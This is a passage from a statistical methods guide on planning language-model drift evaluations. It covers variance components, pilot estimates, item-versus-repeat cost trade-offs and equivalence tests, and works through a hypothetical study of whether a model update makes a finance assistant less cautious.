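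Their paired simulations used one yes-or-no answer per question from each model. In a battery with 12 or 60 answers per item, the item averages follow a bell curve more closely, so a t-test on those averages should be more reliable than it was in their simulations. Step 6 of the simulation checks this for the planned design.

The simple design effect assumes that all groups are the same size, so it is inaccurate when they are uneven. Suppose a battery of 100 questions has 50 about pensions and five on each of ten other topics, and an update moves all the questions in a topic together. The battery has 11 topics, but it is only as informative as 100²/(50² + 10 × 5²), or about 3.6, topics of equal size.

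Precision also depends on how an evaluator draws items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested advance predictions of precision on GSM-Symbolic, a set of math problems made by varying templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. On held-out questions, the ratio of the two standard deviations was 3.52. The simple design effect predicted 2.77, while a formula that followed the actual sampling plan predicted 3.49. The predictions differed because the pool of templates was limited, and drawing a large share of it reduces the variation between samples.

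A drift study can use the same correction if its claim concerns a fixed pool of N dilemmas. The evaluator multiplies ω² by (1 − n/N). When the battery includes the whole pool, item variance drops to zero, as it does for any fixed battery.

Some evaluators plan to use a mixed model, a regression that estimates the average shift together with the variance from items, wordings and judges. Simple power formulas rarely cover this kind of model, especially when some answers are missing. Evaluators can instead estimate power by fitting the model to each simulated dataset, and they will also learn how often the fitting fails.

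### Choosing the smallest drift that matters

The rest of this section gives a full plan for a hypothetical study. A company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about money, and it wants to know whether the next update will make the model less cautious.

The evaluator first decides the smallest drift the study should detect. If 10,000 customers a month ask about their savings, a fall of five percentage points in the share of cautious answers means 500 more incautious answers a month. The company would delay the update for a fall of that size but not for a much smaller one, so the evaluator sets δ = 5 percentage points.

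Published studies also justify their thresholds this way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses five points as its smallest difference of interest because the two groups of models it compares were 30 to 48 points apart. It also reports results for thresholds of three and seven points.

The evaluator should not take δ from a pilot, because pilots estimate effects imprecisely. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports a pilot with 100 cases in which one model showed an effect of 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 19.1. Detecting an effect of 8.8 points would take about 400 cases, but an effect of 19 points would take fewer than 100, and an effect of 2 points would take more than 7,000. For another model, the sample size calculated from the pilot was about 1,800 cases, yet the main run reached significance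 with 300.

### Running the pilot

A pilot is much more useful for estimating noise. The evaluator writes 15 items in six wordings each and collects ten repeats per wording from two existing versions of the model, for 1,800 answers in total. The two versions must differ, because tests with planted drift have shown that the variance rises as a model changes.

The evaluator estimates the three components in order:

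1. The variance among the ten repeats of each wording, averaged over wordings and versions, is 0.15. This is σ².
2. Within each item, the measured shift varies between wordings with a variance of 0.04. Answer noise accounts for 2σ²/K = 0.03 of this, which leaves γ² = 0.01.
3. The average shift varies between items with a variance of 0.0167. Wordings account for γ²/V = 0.0017 and answers for 2σ²/(VK) = 0.005, which leaves ω² = 0.01.

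The true shift therefore has a standard deviation of 10 points between items and another 10 between wordings of the same item. A model with an 82% chance of answering cautiously on every item would produce the figure of 0.15.

If the battery includes rewordings of existing questions, all versions of a question must stay on the same side of the split between pilot and main study. Qiu at first divided the math templates without keeping versions together, and in each split 28 to 37 of the pilot's roughly 35 original questions also appeared in the supposedly separate test data. The overlap made one of the corrections look more accurate than it was.

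### Comparing designs

Putting the components into the variance formula for items, wordings and repeats gives the following:

| Wordings × repeats | Detectable drift with 30 items | Items to detect 5 points | Answers per version | Items if ω² is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 28.9 points | 1,005 | 1,005 | 1,037 |
| 6 × 2 | 9.8 points | 116 | 1,392 | 147 |
| 6 × 10 | 6.6 points | 53 | 3,180 | 84 |
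| 6 × unlimited | 5.5 points | 37 | unlimited | 69 |

With 30 items, no number of repeats makes a five-point drift detectable. The evaluator needs more items, and the number needed depends on how many times the model answers each one. Calculating that number with the multiplier of 2.8 gives a result about two items too low, because it doesn't allow for the t-distribution.

Asking each of 1,005 items once takes the fewest answers, but it is the cheapest design only if an item costs less than one answer. With six wordings per item, ten repeats of each wording are cheaper than two once an item costs more than about 57 answers. Suppose an item costs $10 to write, reword and check, and an answer costs one cent, including judging. Testing both versions would then cost about $10,070 with single answers, $1,190 with six wordings and two repeats, and $590 with six wordings and ten repeats. Using 19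 repeats, the cheapest number for six wordings, would save only another $40.

This reverses when answers are expensive. If each answer required a long agent task costing $5, the 6 × 10 design would cost about $32,000, more than twice as much as the 6 × 2 design.

Sound items can cost far more than $10. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labeled by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys. It cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. Value questions need careful review too. Kaplan checked every question against several criteria, including whether any reasonable reviewer would dispute the aligned answer and whether the setting makes clear who has authority when the right answer depends on it. A team that hurried to write a thousand items would probably skip such checks and write repetitive items.

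Some studies calculate the wrong quantity. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with coding models, used a pilot to choose the number of repeats but did not calculate how many tasks it needed. It used 36 tasks, and in one comparison the smallest detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the study could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of 27.6 points.

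### How far to trust the pilot

The last column of the table assumes that the true item variance is twice the pilot's estimate. The 6 × 10 design then needs 84 items instead of 53, while the design with single answers needs only 3% more, because most of its variance comes from answer noise. An evaluator who kept the original sample sizes would have 61% power with 6 × 10, 70% with 6 × 2 and 79% with single answers. Designs that use fewer items and more repeats therefore lose the most power when ω² is underestimated.

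A pilot of 15 items could easily be wrong by that much. If the item averages follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their variance runs from 0.54 to 2.5 times the estimate. The number of items needed for the 6 × 10 design could then be from 29 to 131. If the pilot had used two repeats instead of ten, answer noise would have made the item variance harder to estimate, and the range would have been 21 to 224.

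In Qiu's experiments with real data, larger pilots gave more accurate predictions. With 6 source questions, the error in predicting the ratio between the two GSM-Symbolic designs usually fell between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions, the range narrowed to between −11% and +16%, and it was about as narrow with 24. These predictions were for single scores, and differences between two versions may be harder to predict.

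The variance estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high. With 15 items, about 55% of pilots underestimate the variance, and the studies planned from them are too small. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that undersized studies were much less common when planned with an upper confidence bound on the pilot variance instead of the estimate. For 15 items, an 80% upper bound is 1.48 times the estimate, which raises the 6 × 10 design from 53 items to 78.

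A pilot also costs money. Qiu's used 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for a full evaluation with 100 problems. He concludes that a pilot is worth the cost if its estimates are used for many evaluations, but not if it is run only to choose one design. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with public results, results from three earlier systems were enough to predict the precision for a typical new one. A company that tests every update can likewise use its past comparisons as pilots. It should leave some margin in its sample size, since the next update may affect the items more unevenly than previous ones did.

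### Planning for a claim of no drift

The company would like to be able to say that the update did not change the model's caution by more than five points. This requires an equivalence test, in which the 90% confidence interval must fit inside the tolerated margin. If the true average drift is zero, the number of items is:

n = 8.56 × (ω² + γ²/V + 2σ²/(VK)) / margin²

The factor is (1.645 + 1.282)². The first number comes from the 90% interval. The second replaces 0.84 because the interval can now miss on either side, so 80% power requires the chance of a miss on each side to be 10%, not 20%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives 0.84 as the value for planning such tests under a true difference of zero. Using that value here would lower the factor to 6.18 and the power to 60%.

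With a margin of five points and the pilot's variance components, the evaluator needs 1,097 items with one answer each, 126 items with the 6 × 2 design, or 58 with the 6 × 10 design. If ω² is 0.02, the 6 × 10 design needs 92 items.

If caution has truly fallen by two points, the 6 × 10 design needs about 115 items instead of 58, and the required number grows without limit as the true drift approaches the margin.

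Without such a calculation, a study may have almost no chance of success. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an earlier comparison of two training methods, with two training runs of each. The methods' average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 had failed to show that they were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai found that, given the variation between runs, the test had only about a 3% chance of succeeding. Even if the methods were identical, 80% power would have required about 12 runs of each.

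*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from its own results, so it calls them "exclusion bounds". They rule out larger effects but don't show that two conditions are equivalent. One bound, at 0.43 standard deviations, was so wide that the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

### Fixing the plan

The evaluator wants enough items to support a conclusion of either drift or no drift, even if ω² is twice the pilot's estimate. Supporting a claim of no drift takes more items, 92, and correcting for the t-distribution adds two. The evaluator therefore plans to use 94 items in six wordings, with ten repeats per wording from each version, spread over five dates because an unchanged service can vary from day to day. That makes 5,640 answers per version, at a total cost of about $1,050.

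The formula gives this design about 96% power to detect a five-point drift if the pilot estimates are right, and 84% if ω² has doubled. If the drift comes entirely from a 50-point fall on one item in ten, ω² is 0.0225 and the power is about 80%. The evaluator should check that last figure by simulation, because only roughly nine items would move. The other cases worth simulating are a model that starts at 95% caution instead of 82%, a battery in which some topics have many more items than others, and an update that moves individual items in both directions but leaves the average unchanged. The last case tests the false alarm rate more severely than an unchanged model does.

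Once the simulations are satisfactory, the evaluator writes down the plan and stops changing it. The plan should state the two model versions and their settings, the items and wordings, the judge and its instructions, the statistical test, the grouping of related items, and the margin. It should also state how to handle refusals and answers that the judge can't score, because these choices can change the result. If the evaluator intends to look at the data before collection ends, the plan needs a sequential test.

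*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a protocol for comparing models across languages, is a strict example of such a plan. It requires a separate pilot and a simulation of the complete testing schedule, and it freezes the margins and sample sizes before data collection. If the required precision costs more than the budget allows, collection stays on hold and the standard does not change. Researchers with a limited budget for a drift study can instead raise δ to a shift they can detect, provided they report the change.

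### What to report

Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the name of the statistical test, its significance level, the effect size, the sample size and the power. The power must come from a drift chosen in advance, not from the measured one. A report on value drift should also include:

- the exact versions, access route, dates, temperature and reasoning settings
- the number of items, wordings and repeats, and how the evaluator chose the items
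- whether the conclusion concerns these items only or a wider population
- the judge, its instructions and any comparison with human scores
- the mean score of each version, and the difference with its 95% interval
- the method behind the standard error, including which answers it groups together
- the estimates of σ², γ² and ω², so that others can plan their own studies
- the result of a null test
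- refusals and excluded answers, counted separately for each version
- the minimum detectable effect and, for any claim of no drift, the margin and the 90% interval
- every value tested, including those that showed no shift
- the individual scores, if the evaluator can publish them

In the invented study, the company might report: "Caution fell by 3.1 points (95% interval 0.5 to 5.7; 90% interval 0.9 to 5.3) on 94 items in six wordings, with ten repeats per version. The design could detect a drift of 3.8 points with 80% power." The model has become less cautious, since the 95% interval excludes zero. But the 90% interval extends just past five points, so the company can't claim the fall is within its margin.
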